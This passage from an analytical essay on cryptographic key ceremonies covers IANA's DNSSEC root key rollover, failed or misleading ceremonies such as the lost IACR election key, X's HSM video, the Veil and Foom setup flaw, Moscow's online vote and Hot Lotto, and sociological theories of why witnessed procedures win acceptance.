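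The representatives also have no say over the contents of the root zone. IANA checks requests to change it, and Verisign makes the changes. If all 21 representatives resigned tomorrow, websites would keep working, because Verisign would still have the signatures from the last ceremony. IANA would have to find replacements or open the boxes by force before those signatures expired.

### A jammed safe, a pandemic and an abandoned key

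In February 2020, a safe's lock failed and IANA had to postpone a ceremony, by two days according to the officer writing for APNIC. When nobody can open a safe, IANA's procedure is to force it open, check the contents, record what happened and replace the lock, with an administrator and an internal witness present. A short delay did not endanger resolvers, because IANA must schedule each ceremony at least 33 days before the quarter it covers.

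The pandemic was a more serious test, because the system relied on people from several countries being able to travel to the United States. According to the LACNIC account, IANA could not hold one of the ceremonies and used signatures it had made in advance. IANA had changed its policy in April 2020 to allow signatures to be made further ahead than usual. It withholds these signatures from Verisign until they come within the normal limit of 180 days. Otherwise, a thief could steal a supply of signatures from Verisign that would remain useful for many months.

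For the remote ceremonies, the same officer received a FedEx envelope containing a sheet of numbers, and used the envelope to send the deposit-box key to the United States. The officer checked the numbers during a ceremony on Zoom. This preserved a public record and gave the officers something to verify. But an officer who had mailed a key to ICANN could no longer withhold it, and no one watching on Zoom could feel whether a bag had been cut and glued. In-person ceremonies returned in 2022.

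The third problem was the hardware. IANA generated a new root key on 27 April 2023 to replace the one from 2016. *The 2024-2026 Root Zone KSK Rollover* (2026), by Wessels and Roy Arends of ICANN, explains that the HSMs had reached the end of their manufacturer's support, so the key would have outlived support for the devices protecting it. IANA bought HSMs from a different manufacturer and generated another key, KSK-2024, on 26 April 2024. IANA's *Trust Anchors and Rollovers* lists the 2023 key as "Abandoned" and links to the ceremony that produced it.

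The 2023 ceremony had apparently produced a sound key. It was abandoned because the HSM model went off the market, which more care during the ceremony could not have prevented. The key had never signed the root zone, so the main effect was a year's delay.

Smaller departures from the script are common. A crypto officer reported in LACNIC (2025) that ceremony 57, in April 2025, was the first without any in the officer's two years in the role. IANA learns from these departures. According to APNIC, for example, it added a plastic shield so that nobody could inspect the contacts of a memory card. IANA (2026) nevertheless announced a sixteenth consecutive "exception-free" audit of the root key. Both can be true because an auditor's exception is a failure of the controls, while an exception to the script may be a step that somebody performed in the wrong order. A reader who didn't know this might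 think the ceremonies had gone perfectly for sixteen years.

IANA records its small mistakes, which makes its records more believable. If no script contained a correction, an outsider would have reason to wonder whether the internal witness was writing everything down.

### Changing the key under everyone's feet

On 11 October 2026, IANA replaced the key that had signed the root since 2018. Such a change, called a rollover, is unusually difficult at the root. If the operator of example.org changes its key, it can ask the operator of .org to publish the new key's hash. Geoff Huston of APNIC points out in *Rolling the root key* (2026) that the root has no higher level to authenticate its new key. Every resolver that checks signatures has to obtain it in some other way.

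Many resolvers accept a new root key automatically. IANA adds the new key to the root zone and signs it with the old one. A resolver that sees the new key there, properly signed, for 30 days adds it to the keys it accepts. The wait protects against theft of the KSK. A thief could sign a key of their own, but would have to keep genuine answers from reaching the resolver for a month before it accepted that key. Other resolvers receive the new key with a software update, and a few administrators install it by hand.

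| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 26 April 2024 | IANA generates KSK-2024 at a ceremony |
| July 2024 | IANA publishes it on its website |
| 11 January 2025 | KSK-2024 appears in the root zone |
| 10 February 2025 | Resolvers with automatic updating should accept it |
| 11 October 2026 | KSK-2024 replaces KSK-2017 as the signing key |
| 11 January 2027 | Planned revocation of KSK-2017 |
| 22 March 2027 | Planned removal of KSK-2017 from the root zone |

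IANA had changed the root key only once before. It planned that change for October 2017 but postponed it for a year because signals from resolvers suggested that some didn't have the new key. Many of the signals turned out to be unreliable, though a few organisations suffered disruptions in 2018 because they hadn't prepared.

Before the second change, two methods of measurement gave very different results. Some resolvers report to the root servers which root keys they accept. Wessels and Arends found in July 2026 that more than 95% of those resolvers had KSK-2024. The figure is encouraging, but it counts a resolver that serves one laptop the same as one that serves millions of people, and it leaves out resolvers that don't report.

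Huston instead tried to count users by placing small tests in online advertisements. The tests made people's browsers look up special names, which a resolver should answer differently depending on which keys it accepts. In April 2026, fewer than 20% of the users behind signature-checking resolvers appeared to have the new key, which Huston thought improbable. When he added one more lookup to the test, the figure fell from 17% to 12%, although the resolvers had presumably not changed. The method relies on an error message that prompts computers to try another resolver, which muddles the results.

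Huston estimated before the change that about 60 million users were behind resolvers that had not accepted KSK-2024. Those resolvers would fail to look up any name once the old key stopped signing. JPRS's *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), a notice from the company that runs Japan's .jp domain, summarises what ICANN announced four days after the switch. ICANN said the change had gone to plan, but it was still assessing reports that some systems were affected.

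In Huston's measurements, the share of the world's users whose resolvers check signatures stayed at about 39% to 40%. This rules out both a large failure and administrators turning off the checks in great numbers to get their systems working again. But 60 million people are about 1% of internet users. If all of them had lost their connection, the share might have fallen from 40% to 39%, so the measurements can't show that nobody was cut off.

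### Acceptance by default

The new key is now in use for more than two billion people, and hardly any of them know it exists. Wessels and Arends describe the work as "largely invisible to the public". In slides for DNS-OARC, an organisation of DNS operators and researchers, ICANN advised that most users adopt the key automatically through software updates. The resolver program Unbound included the key from August 2024, five months before it appeared in the root zone.

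Acceptance matters most among the few people who maintain resolver software. IANA wrote to them in 2024 and encouraged them to start distributing the new key. Once they did, everyone who installed the update accepted the key without making a decision. A high adoption rate shows that this distribution works, but it is not evidence that the ceremony persuaded anyone. The rate would have been much the same if IANA had generated the key without witnesses and the maintainers had trusted it anyway.

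The ceremony may still have helped persuade the maintainers. They can read the scripts and logs, and many of them belong to the same professional community as the crypto officers. If a respected officer had refused to vouch for the event, some maintainers might have withheld the key. No respected officer has done so, so the adoption figures can't show how much the maintainers rely on the officers' word.

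Resolvers also take much longer to accept a new key than a ceremony takes to generate one. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Emergency KSK Rollover Plan* (2025) sets a target of restoring essential operations, including generating a new root key, within 48 hours of a disaster. A resolver that updates automatically would need another 30 days to accept that key, and software that nobody updates would never receive it. IANA now plans to publish each new key about two years before it is due to start signing, so that a spare is ready most of the time.

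The slow pace of key changes also affects the move to post-quantum cryptography. The KSK uses RSA, and ICANN's *Proposal for Root Zone KSK Algorithm Rollover* (2026) prepares for a switch to ECDSA, an elliptic-curve algorithm that is just as vulnerable to quantum computers. Huston notes that most DNSSEC keys are used so briefly that their owners can wait to adopt post-quantum methods. The root key is the exception, because each of the first two stayed in use for about eight years.

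*Root KSK Ceremony 62* (2026) records that IANA destroyed two of its old HSMs at the August 2026 ceremony and published a certificate of destruction. After KSK-2017 retires, staff must delete it from the remaining HSMs and destroy its backups. As in a trusted setup, witnesses can't confirm that no other copy exists. This is less serious for a root key, because a resolver that has processed the key's revocation will reject anything it signs.

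A surviving copy of a revoked private key would still endanger resolvers that missed the revocation. In July 2026, seven years after IANA revoked its first root key, about 3.5% of the resolvers that report which keys they trust still accepted it.

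## Ceremonies that failed, misled or went unchecked

IANA's root key ceremonies continued despite a jammed safe and a pandemic because the planners had expected trouble and left time to deal with it. Other organisers have prepared less well, or have held ceremonies that didn't cover the part of the system that later failed.

### The cryptographers who lost a key

The International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR) is a leading professional body for cryptographers. In October 2025 it opened an online election for three directors and four officers. It used Helios, an open-source voting system that encrypts votes in the voter's browser. Three members served as trustees. Each held a private key, and nobody could decrypt the tally unless all three used their keys.

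Two of them did so after voting closed on 16 November. The third, Moti Yung, had lost his key, so nobody could ever learn the result. Turner reports in *Leading Encryption Body Cancels Vote After Losing Encryption Key* that the association cancelled the election and started another on 21 November with the same candidates. Michel Abdalla replaced Yung, who had resigned as a trustee. Any two of the three keys would now be enough to reveal the result, and the trustees would have clearer written procedures.

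Members could see the problem on the election's public page, which showed that two trustees had uploaded their parts of the decryption and one had not, but the page could not show why. A trustee who wanted to block an election could withhold a key and say it was lost. There is no sign that Yung did this, but outsiders have only his word and the association's that the key was lost.

The rule had led members to believe, correctly, that two trustees could not get at their votes without the third. Schneier (2025), in *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key*, quotes the association's notice, which presents the rule as protection against collusion. heise online's *WTF* remarks that the cryptographers apparently considered collusion a much greater risk than locking themselves out. Ben Adida, who created Helios, called managing secret keys "the hardest part of this", even for the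 world's best cryptographers. Newser's *Cryptographers' Secret Vote Has One Bizarre Problem* repeats his comment from The New York Times.

An example with invented numbers shows what the association gained and lost by changing the rule. Suppose each trustee, independently of the others, has a 2% chance of losing their key and a 5% chance of being willing to collude.

| Keys needed | Chance that too few keys survive | Chance that enough trustees would collude |
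|---|---|---|
| 3 of 3 | 5.9% | 0.013% |
| 2 of 3 | 0.12% | 0.73% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.008% | 0.12% |
| 5 of 9 | 0.00004% | 0.003% |

The new rule makes a lost election about 50 times less likely but successful collusion almost 60 times more likely. Recruiting more trustees eases this trade-off. With nine trustees and a threshold of five, both risks are lower than under the association's original rule.

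Estonia has used the 5-of-9 rule for its national online elections. According to *UC Modelling and Security Analysis of the Estonian IVXV Internet Voting System* (2021), the nine trustees meet and watch a hardware security module (HSM) generate the key, split it and store the shares on nine smart cards. A single device holds the whole key before the split, so dividing it among nine trustees gives no protection if that device leaks it. The table leaves out this risk.

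### What trustees actually do

*REACTIVE*, by Benaloh, Naehrig and Pereira, argues that election trustees protect voters less than such calculations suggest. Anyone can recheck the count in a verifiable election without any secret information, but the secrecy of the votes depends on the trustees. Colluding trustees could therefore read votes but could not secretly change the result. The paper finds that trustees rarely understand their task well and typically all run the same software, and it describes many as "automata who just push the buttons they are told to".

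A clear example is a 2022 election in Franklin County, Idaho. The trustees were ordinary citizens using devices they had been given with the software already installed. Each device opened only with its trustee's fingerprint, but the election administrator kept the devices in safes with memory sticks that held copies of the keys. The fingerprints suggested that the citizens controlled the keys, when in practice the administrator did. Little was at stake, since only 113 people's ballots were involved and officials kept no link between the paper ballots and the voters.

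A university election at UCLouvain in Belgium gave the trustees more control. They came from different groups of voters and worked with outside experts, using laptops without hard drives or network connections. The program that made the keys was short enough for an expert to read during the meeting. Afterwards, the trustees compared the public keys on the election website with their own copies.

The program could be short because the election needed every trustee's key, as the IACR's did. Software for a true threshold rule is much longer and passes messages between the trustees in several rounds, so even an expert may be reluctant to review it on the spot. Benaloh and colleagues mention a simpler way to get a 2-of-3 rule, in which three trustees sit around a table and each gives a copy of their key to the person on their left. Any two then hold all three keys.

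Experts can also miss mistakes in the longer protocols they design. Benaloh and colleagues found one in a 2013 security proof for a threshold protocol. If there are three trustees and all three are required, the last can wait for the others to publish their numbers, then choose her contribution so that she already knows the secret for the final public key. She can send an honest trustee made-up numbers that pass every check. Belenios, a voting system whose documentation cites the proof, happens to include an extra check that prevents the attack.

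Even organisers who don't care how anyone voted have a motive to undermine the trustees by keeping copies of all their keys. If a trustee loses a key, the public will probably blame the organisers and their suppliers more than the volunteer. A secret copy of Yung's key would have saved the IACR election, but it would also have broken the promise to voters.

Benaloh and colleagues propose replacing the trustees with several protected processors, which would log every decryption and sign a statement once they had erased their keys. Observers could then check what the processors had decrypted, which they can't do with human trustees. This only works if the hardware does what its manufacturer claims, and Benaloh and colleagues acknowledge that processors of this kind have a long history of leaks.

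### Seven hours of video

The social network X introduced an encrypted chat service in 2025. To let people read their messages on a new phone, X stores a backup of each user's private key, which the user recovers with a four-digit PIN. Only 10,000 such PINs exist, so the backup is safe only if the number of guesses is limited. X's *About Chat* explains that the app splits the key into three shares and stores them on three services, called realms. Recovery takes two shares. Two of the realms use hardware security modules (HSMs), which erase or lock a share after 20 wrong guesses, so someone guessing at random would succeed 0.2% of the time.

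X runs all three realms. If the HSMs were missing or badly set up, X could get around the limit and read people's messages. Critics pointed this out in June 2025. An engineer at X replied that the HSMs existed, but the company had published no record of a setup ceremony. It later released the devices' public keys and a video of the commissioning ceremony.

The security developer Matthew Garrett, who had been one of the critics, wrote in *Where are we on XChat security?* in October 2025 that he had not watched the "almost 7 hours of video" and had been unable to confirm that the published keys were the ones generated during the ceremony. He said he might have missed the right moment, because X's video player kept stalling when he tried to jump ahead. He thought X could probably have faked the whole event with enough effort, but he had no reason to believe that it had.

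Garrett's main objection would stand even if the ceremony was flawless. When the app starts, it asks X's server for the public keys of the realms. The server gave Garrett the published keys, but it could give somebody else the keys of a machine that intercepts and reads traffic to the HSMs. X could then recover that person's private key. The remedy is remote attestation, in which the HSM sends the app a signed statement of what it is and what software it runs, and the app refuses to continue if the statement is wrong. Garrett called it "unforgivable" to launch without this.

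In its *Cryptography primer*, X tells developers that its HSMs will not give up a share even to an administrator with full access to the servers, and that the ceremony is "publicly documented". X also explains there that the app gets the details of the realms from X's own systems, which is the weakness Garrett described. The video may be good evidence that X set up certain devices properly in 2025, but it is not evidence that a particular user's phone is communicating with them today.

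The video also seems to have reached few of the people it might have reassured. When X released a separate iPhone app, CyberInsider reported that two researchers, who work under the name Mysk, had found all the realms at addresses belonging to X. It also said there was no clear evidence of HSMs and called for independent audits. By then, the ceremony and at least one audit were already public. The security firm Trail of Bits had spent four weeks on a review, and its summary, *X XChat* (2025), lists six findings, three of them serious. These concern how the app handles keys and messages, and none concerns the ceremony.

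IANA's annotated scripts help viewers find a particular step in its footage. Without such a guide, even an interested expert may be unwilling to spend the time needed to check a public seven-hour recording.

### A setup with no contributors

Veil was a small privacy service on the Base blockchain. Users deposited 0.1 ETH (Ethereum's currency) at a time and could later withdraw the money elsewhere by proving in zero knowledge that they had made one of the deposits. In February 2026, someone used 29 forged proofs to withdraw 2.9 ETH, worth about $5,000. zkSecurity's *On ZK Security, ZK Summit, and a Decade of Progress* calls this the first known malicious attack on a live system of this kind.

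Veil used Groth16 proofs, which need a second setup phase for each program. Nobody ever contributed to this phase for Veil, according to *The First ZK Exploits Happened, and They Weren't What We Expected*, a post-mortem by zkSecurity, a firm that audits such systems. The standard software starts the phase with two of the public parameters set to the same placeholder value, and the first contribution is supposed to change one of them. Veil launched with the two values still equal, which allows anyone to forge proofs without knowing a trapdoor.

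The one-honest-participant assumption was false in the simplest possible way, because the second phase had no participants at all.

The lottery application Foom contained the same mistake, which put far more money at risk, about $1.5 million by zkSecurity's estimate. White-hat hackers, who break into systems to protect their owners, took the money out before a thief could. One of them worked for zkSecurity. Some websites reported the rescue as a robbery. Veil's attacker returned the money without being asked, according to Rekt News' *The Unfinished Proof*, and another security team secured the rest.

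Neither case involved a public show that misled anybody, but sharing the first phase of a Groth16 setup between projects could mislead users. A developer can truthfully say that an application rests on a ceremony with dozens of contributors, even if nobody contributed to its own second phase. Foom had also offered a large reward since June 2025 to anyone who could break it. Nobody claimed it for about eight months, which a user might reasonably have taken as a sign that experts had looked and found nothing.

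The parameters were public, and anyone could have found the fault by comparing two values in a short file. zkSecurity conceded that the same thing could have happened to one of its own clients, since clients often ask auditors to examine the program but not how they deploy it. The firm will now insist on reviewing both. After the attacks, another company, Dedaub, searched many blockchains for the same fault and found no other affected application holding significant money.

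### The key to Moscow's online vote

Russia held a parliamentary election from 17 to 19 September 2021, with online voting in Moscow and six other regions. Officials had publicly split the private key for decrypting the votes among several holders, who combined the parts after voting closed. Moscow ran its own voting system, and the other six regions used a federal one.

Splitting a key in this way can stop any one official from reading votes early. It works only if the person or machine that generated the key kept no copy, and if nobody can learn the votes by other means. It does not affect who receives a ballot, whether anyone pressures voters, or whether the encrypted votes officials count are the ones people cast.

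The dispute in Moscow was about the count. Russian Election Monitor's *Remote electronic voting* (2021) reports that the online results arrived late and radically changed the outcome. *Experience and Prospects of Remote Electronic Voting* reports that the ruling party, United Russia, won 29.4% of the 1,946,000 votes cast at polling stations and 44.8% of the 1,893,000 cast online. The online vote therefore raised the party's share in the city from 29.4% to about 37%.

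People chose whether to vote online, so online and paper voters may have had different views, and the difference in their results does not prove fraud. The authorities denied that anyone had falsified the results. They attributed the delay to a feature that let Muscovites change their online vote, and the difference to government supporters' greater willingness to vote online. Meduza's *Stop the steal rock the vote* (2021) describes how mathematicians, political scientists and economists argued over hourly voting patterns, efforts to mobilise voters and Moscow's changes to its blockchain. They had to rely on this indirect evidence because technical obstacles made it hard for the public to check the votes directly.

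Officials also cite the blockchain as proof that nobody can tamper with the votes, but according to Ridl's *Why Russia's electronic voting system threatens electoral integrity worldwide*, executive authorities control every computer that maintains it. Moscow also had an undisclosed second blockchain, as the technical team of the city's IT department later confirmed. Ridl reports that an unprotected table held recorded votes together with logs of their encryption, which the organisers could have used to work out how each person had voted. If so, they could have read the votes without the private key, however carefully its holders had guarded their parts.

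The holders could have done everything correctly without knowing any of this. They could see that a key had opened some encrypted votes, but not where those votes had come from. In the federal system, voters who found their vote missing from the blockchain could neither vote again nor prove that the system was at fault. The organisers never published a full description of that system, so *Russian Federal Remote E-voting Scheme of 2021* reconstructs it from incomplete sources.

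Researchers had already found flaws in Moscow's cryptography before the city's first online election in 2019. *Breaking the encryption scheme of the Moscow Internet voting system* (2019) reports Pierrick Gaudry and Alexander Golovnev's tests of the published code. The keys were so short that the two could calculate the private keys from the public ones in far less than the test's 12-hour limit. Dividing such a private key into shares would not protect it, because anyone could calculate the whole key from the public one. The developers changed the code, but the researchers found that the new version still leaked information about people's votes. The developers fixed this too, but kept making major changes until shortly before the election.

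None of these findings proves that anybody altered votes in 2021, but they show that the organisers controlled the records that would have revealed any tampering. The public ceremony addressed the fear that one official might read the votes early, not the allegation that the authorities as a whole had changed the result.

### A rigged draw behind glass

Hot Lotto was a lottery sold in several American states. A computer chose the numbers in a locked, glass-walled room in Iowa, with cameras running and witnesses present. Eddie Tipton, head of information security at the association that ran the game, had written the software, and an outside laboratory had tested it. On 23 December 2010, he bought the ticket that won a jackpot of more than $14 million in the draw six days later.

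Tipton's program produced properly random numbers on most days. On three dates each year, if the draw fell on certain weekdays and late enough in the evening, the program switched to a predictable method that let him narrow millions of possible combinations down to a few hundred. He and his associates won prizes in five states between 2005 and 2011, always in draws on 23 November or 29 December.

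No witness at a draw noticed anything. The scheme was exposed because employees could not play and the lottery would not pay an anonymous winner. Nearly a year after the draw, lawyers tried to claim the jackpot for a trust without naming the buyer, and the lottery refused. In 2014, investigators released a shop's video of the ticket purchase, and people who knew Tipton recognised his voice. Experts later found the hidden instructions on an old lottery computer from Wisconsin. Tipton pleaded guilty in 2017.

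The locked room and the witnesses were there to show the public that nobody could interfere with the draw, and probably nobody did that night. But Tipton had put the instructions into the machine long before, so the witnesses were guarding a computer that was already rigged. The laboratory's tests would also have produced normal results on almost any date. Peter Todd saw the same danger in the Zcash disc image.

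To catch the fraud, a witness watching through glass would have had to know what the program was supposed to do with a given input and check that it had done so. Anyone can check the transcript of a trusted setup in this way.

### An identity card from no country

Participants at a key-signing party are supposed to check the evidence of each other's identity themselves. In May 2006, at the Debian software project's annual conference in Mexico, the developer Martin Krafft tested how well they did this. He showed the others an identity card from the Transnational Republic, a political art project whose documents have no official standing. The card carried his real name and photograph.

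Most of the people who examined the card accepted it. Krafft soon revealed the experiment himself, and an argument followed. Another developer urged people to withdraw their signatures from his key because he had deceived them, although nobody had certified a false identity. The same method would have worked for someone using a false name, who would have had no reason to reveal it.

Participants in such a line quickly look at dozens of documents from many countries. They can compare a face with a photograph, but few know what a genuine Finnish or Brazilian identity card looks like. Many of those who accepted Krafft's card had checked only that it matched him.

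### Lost keys, unwatched records, omitted steps and the wrong witnesses

The six cases failed in four ways, and additional witnesses would have helped with only some of them.

| What failed | Case | Who noticed | What would have helped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Somebody lost a key | IACR election | The trustees and anyone who looked at the election page | A spare share |
| Nobody is known to have checked the record | X's chat service | A critic who tried to match the keys | A guide to the video, and an app that checks the HSMs itself |
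| Somebody left out a step | Veil and Foom | An attacker, then white-hat hackers | One competent person comparing two numbers |
| People witnessed the wrong thing | Moscow, Hot Lotto and the Debian party | Outside analysts, investigators and Krafft himself | Checks on the votes, the software and the card's issuer |

The mathematical flaw in Zcash's first parameters also belongs in the last row, because the Witnesses guarded their secrets but published the numbers that created the danger. A larger audience would not have helped in any of these cases. For example, people watching Tipton's computer draw the numbers would have learned nothing about its program.

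Only the lost key was certain to be discovered, because the election could not finish without it. Foom ran for months with worthless proofs, Tipton's scheme worked for years, and outsiders learned of the card because Krafft told them. The known cases therefore probably understate how often people witness the wrong thing, and a long record of ceremonies without visible trouble is better evidence that the organisers don't lose keys than that nobody has cheated.

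## Theories of why witnessed procedures win acceptance

Few of the people who rely on a key ceremony can judge whether it was done properly, yet most accept the result. Sociologists, historians and philosophers have tried to explain this kind of acceptance, usually while studying royal processions, laboratories, courts or schools. Some think a public event gives people something they need, while others suspect it mainly protects the organisers from awkward questions. Most of these scholars were not thinking about cryptography, so applying their theories to key ceremonies takes some guesswork.

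### Knowing that everyone else knows

*Rational Ritual* (Chwe, 2001) begins with coordination problems, in which each person wants to join in only if enough others do. In one example, two colleagues on a crowded bus mainly want each other's company. A friend on the pavement shouts an invitation to both. Each may hear it and still stay on the bus, because neither can tell whether the other heard. If they make eye contact at that moment, each knows that the other heard, knows that the other knows this, and so on without end. Game theorists call this common knowledge.

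Chwe argues that political authority is also a coordination problem, because people are more willing to support a ruler whom others support. He explains royal processions by the crowd, in which each onlooker can see everyone else watching, whereas anthropologists had explained them by the meaning of their symbols. He gives the same explanation for repetition, group dancing and seats arranged in a circle, which all make it obvious that others are paying attention.

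A new currency poses a similar problem, and Pinker, in *When Everyone Knows That Everyone Knows*, extends the idea to financial markets. Suppose that joining the currency is worth 10 to somebody if enough others join and costs them 5 if too few do. If p is the probability that enough others will join, the expected gain is

10p − 5(1 − p) = 15p − 5,

which is positive only if p is more than one third. A cryptographer who is certain that the currency's trusted setup was sound, but puts p at 20%, expects to lose 2 and stays out. If a well-attended ceremony raises p to 60%, the same person expects to gain 4 and joins, without having learned anything new about the setup.

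If this account is right, a public ceremony should win more acceptance than the same evidence sent privately to each user. *The psychology of coordination and common knowledge* reports an experiment that supports the general mechanism: more people took a risk on a partner after a loudspeaker announcement than after private messages. Ethereum's ceremony fits the theory fairly well, because the whole network had to adopt the same parameters and the organisers publicised the number of contributions. The root key fits less well, because software updates coordinate the change for most users. The theory could still apply to the people who maintain that software, but not if they adopt new keys just as readily after a private notice.

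Publicity can also work against the organisers. Chwe notes that crowds at public executions sometimes rescued the condemned, and that Friday prayers in Islam have been used both to show allegiance and to start rebellions. When a ceremony visibly fails, everyone learns that everyone else has seen it fail. But a convincingly faked ceremony would coordinate people as effectively as an honest one.

Other people's acceptance is a good reason for one's own when any option would work as long as everyone chose the same one, as with driving on the right. But it is a poor reason to rely on parameters whose trapdoor somebody may hold, because whoever holds it can exploit it however many people have agreed to use the parameters.

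### Readers as witnesses

The chemist Robert Boyle had to persuade people who could not attend his experiments. In 1659 he acquired an air pump, which used a piston to draw air out of a glass vessel. The pump was expensive, it leaked, and hardly anyone else had one. *Pump and Circumstance* (Shapin, 1984) describes three ways Boyle increased the number of witnesses.

Robert Boyle used three ways to win acceptance for his air-pump experiments. The first was to perform them in front of people whose testimony was trusted, and to name those people. His colleague Robert Hooke wanted them to sign a register. Boyle also published instructions so that others could repeat the experiments. This rarely worked, and after five or six years he had heard of only one or two other pumps fit for use. Steven Shapin considers the third way the most important and calls it virtual witnessing. Boyle wrote reports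 detailed enough that readers could picture the scene and feel no need to see it or repeat it. He printed engravings of the actual pump, admitted its leaks and described failed experiments, so that readers would not suspect him of hiding inconvenient results. He was confident about what had happened but cautious about the causes. Shapin and Simon Schaffer developed the argument in *Leviathan and the Air-Pump* (1985).

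IANA's annotated scripts are much like Boyle's reports, and both include small mistakes. If virtual witnessing explains why people accept the root ceremonies, a frank and detailed record should persuade readers more than a polished summary would. The explanation would be weaker if readers lost confidence after learning of a trivial slip, or if people who had never seen the record accepted the ceremonies just as readily. Detail alone is not enough, since X's seven-hour video was too long for even an interested expert to watch.

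A trusted setup's transcript offers more than Boyle's reports could, because readers can check the calculation themselves. But they still have to rely on the participants' accounts that the secrets were destroyed. Virtual witnessing explains why readers believe a report, but it doesn't show that the report is true, since a careful liar can also supply plenty of detail.

Boyle's public was also restricted. The Royal Society, Boyle's scientific society, described its rooms as public, but Shapin points out that not everyone could come in, and that an Oxford professor's word counted for more than a peasant's. IANA likewise selects its community representatives for their standing and expertise.

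When the Dutch scientist Christiaan Huygens reported a result that seemed to conflict with Boyle's account, Boyle could politely blame Huygens's air pump instead of his reasoning. When a machine produces a result, people can treat it as nobody's doing. This helps keep a dispute civil, but it can also hide the person responsible, as it did when a lottery computer rigged by Eddie Tipton drew the numbers.

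### Taking part and losing allies

The German sociologist Niklas Luhmann called a political system legitimate if people comply with its decisions whatever they think of them, which is an extreme version of descriptive legitimacy. His *Legitimation durch Verfahren* (1969) has not appeared in English, but Shulman's *The Challenge of Stability* (2023) explains it in detail. Shulman translates the title as "Legitimation through Proceedings" because Luhmann thought that the event itself, more than the rules governing it, makes people comply.

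His main example is a lawsuit. Both sides enter it because the outcome is open and they hope to win. By acting as litigants, they acknowledge the judge's role. They have to stick to one version of the facts, which narrows a question of justice to one person's claim about particular events. By observing the court's solemn manners, they also perform "unpaid ceremonial labor" on its behalf. The loser may still believe that the judge was wrong, but has helped to stage the proceedings and has accepted the opponent's right to argue. The loser also has trouble interesting anyone else in the case, and friends start to avoid the subject.

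Luhmann thought it important that the public could attend court, even if few people did. He did not regard spectators as a check on the court, because judges in an open court do their real deliberating elsewhere. He also noticed that judges who apply a fixed rule can redirect complaints from themselves to the rule. The script of a key ceremony protects its administrator in a similar way.

The theory implies that people who take part in a ceremony will find it hard to criticise it afterwards. Peter Todd did a great deal of work in the first Zcash ceremony and then criticised it anyway, and his first-hand experience made the criticism more credible. One participant doesn't refute a theory about society, but his case does show that taking part can strengthen criticism as well as discourage it.

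A trusted setup also differs from a lawsuit because it has no losing side. It either produces a set of parameters or fails to, and no participant prefers one set over another. Luhmann's account applies more naturally to elections, where trustees perform a key ceremony and some candidates must lose.

The philosopher Jürgen Habermas objected that authority is legitimate only if it can be justified to the people who live under it. According to Shulman, Habermas thought Luhmann's theory left no room for public argument about what a government ought to do. Machura (2020) raises an empirical objection in *Legitimation durch Verfahren – was bleibt*, arguing from later research that people accept a procedure's results only if it appears fair. If so, going through the procedure is not enough by itself to produce acceptance. But a procedure can appear fair without being fair, especially when the public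 can't see the part that matters.

### When the ceremony and the work drift apart

The sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan gave a less flattering explanation of formal procedures in *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977). They argue that organisations adopt the departments, professions and procedures that society expects of them because doing so brings support, whether or not it improves the work. This matters most where outsiders can't easily judge the product. A school, for example, can show that it has qualified teachers and an approved curriculum more easily than it can show how much its pupils have learned.

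The expected procedures often get in the way of the work, so organisations let their actual practice depart from them, which Meyer and Rowan call decoupling. Managers avoid looking closely, staff sort out problems informally, and everybody assumes everybody else is acting in good faith. A real inspection would threaten this arrangement, so inspection becomes a ceremony too. Accreditors and other outside bodies often cooperate by accepting credentials without checking them.

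If this view is right, key ceremonies will spread because auditors and customers expect them, even to places where they do little good. They will be most elaborate where the result is hardest to check, and organisers will discourage outsiders from testing what lies behind them. There is some evidence for each prediction. The certificate industry's rulebook makes a ceremony compulsory. In Ethereum's ceremony, the satellite and explosives accompanied the destruction of secrets, the one step that nobody could verify. The Idaho trustees' fingerprint locks gave them no real control of the keys, which is a very clear case of decoupling.

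However, IANA publishes its logs and mistakes, and the Ethereum Foundation paid outsiders to write competing programs. Organisers who only wanted to keep up appearances would have had little reason to do either.

Meyer and Rowan write that the confidence a ceremony creates is "in no way fraudulent", because people who have publicly committed themselves often work harder behind the scenes to make things go well. Zcash's rehearsals, for instance, exposed faults in time for the engineers to deal with them. Expecting an audience may therefore improve the work, even if the audience never understands it.

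Michael Power, a professor of accounting, makes a similar case about auditing in *The Audit Society* (1999). He argues that people expect more of audits than audits can deliver, and that audits can harm the organisations they examine by imposing their own values. A French summary of his work, Cnam's *Séminaire "Philosophie et Management"*, adds that modern auditing checks systems of control more than the activities themselves, and that it transfers power to auditors without making anything more transparent. An auditor who confirms that a certificate authority followed its script will probably miss a danger that the script's writers overlooked.

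This is less true of audits that examine the product, such as the reviews that found real faults in Ethereum's ceremony software and X's chat service. In *Twenty-five years of the audit society*, Power (2024) discusses three weaknesses critics found in his book. He relied heavily on Britain, tended to select cases that already showed the effect he was describing, and lacked a theory of how that effect persists. The second criticism also applies to anyone who judges key ceremonies by the famous failures.

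### Feeling secure and trusting the right people

The security writer Bruce Schneier popularised the term "security theater" in his 2003 book *Beyond Fear* for measures that make people feel safer while doing little or nothing to protect them. In a 2007 essay he defended some of these measures, such as the electronic tags that hospitals put on newborn babies, which set off an alarm if someone carries a baby out. Abductions by strangers are so rare that the tags prevent very few, but parents fear them far more than the risk warrants, and the tags bring that fear closer to the actual risk.

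One could defend a theatrical key ceremony in the same way if the system behind it were already secure, but somebody would have to establish that by other means. Zcash's first ceremony reassured users about the risk of a stolen trapdoor while the published parameters allowed anyone who understood the flaw to counterfeit coins, so it widened the gap between how safe users felt and how safe they were.

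In her 2002 BBC Reith Lectures, *A Question of Trust*, the philosopher Onora O'Neill argued that people should trust the trustworthy and distrust the rest, and doubted that more trust was a sensible goal. She thought transparency often fails to help people tell the difference, because it removes secrecy without preventing deception. It can give people large amounts of material they can't assess, and those who know their words will become public may be evasive. She argued that people need information they can judge and a chance to question whoever supplies it.

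If O'Neill is right, putting more video and logs online will do little to help lay people tell a sound ceremony from a bad one. A researcher could test this by showing people ceremonies of both kinds, with and without the fuller record. Her argument would be weaker if the fuller record made people better at telling them apart. Average trust would be the wrong measure, since it could rise equally for both. On her account, witnesses who understand the system and answer questions about it could be useful. Olaf Kolkman, for example, explained in public what he had checked at a root ceremony and what had gone slightly wrong. Readers still had to rely on him, but they could compare his reasons with those of other engineers.

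### Does the event make cheating harder?

The supportive theories explain why a ceremony might win acceptance, and the sceptical ones explain why that acceptance might be undeserved. Both can be true of the same ceremony, so it helps to ask whether the procedure made cheating harder or only made the participants seem more likely to be honest.

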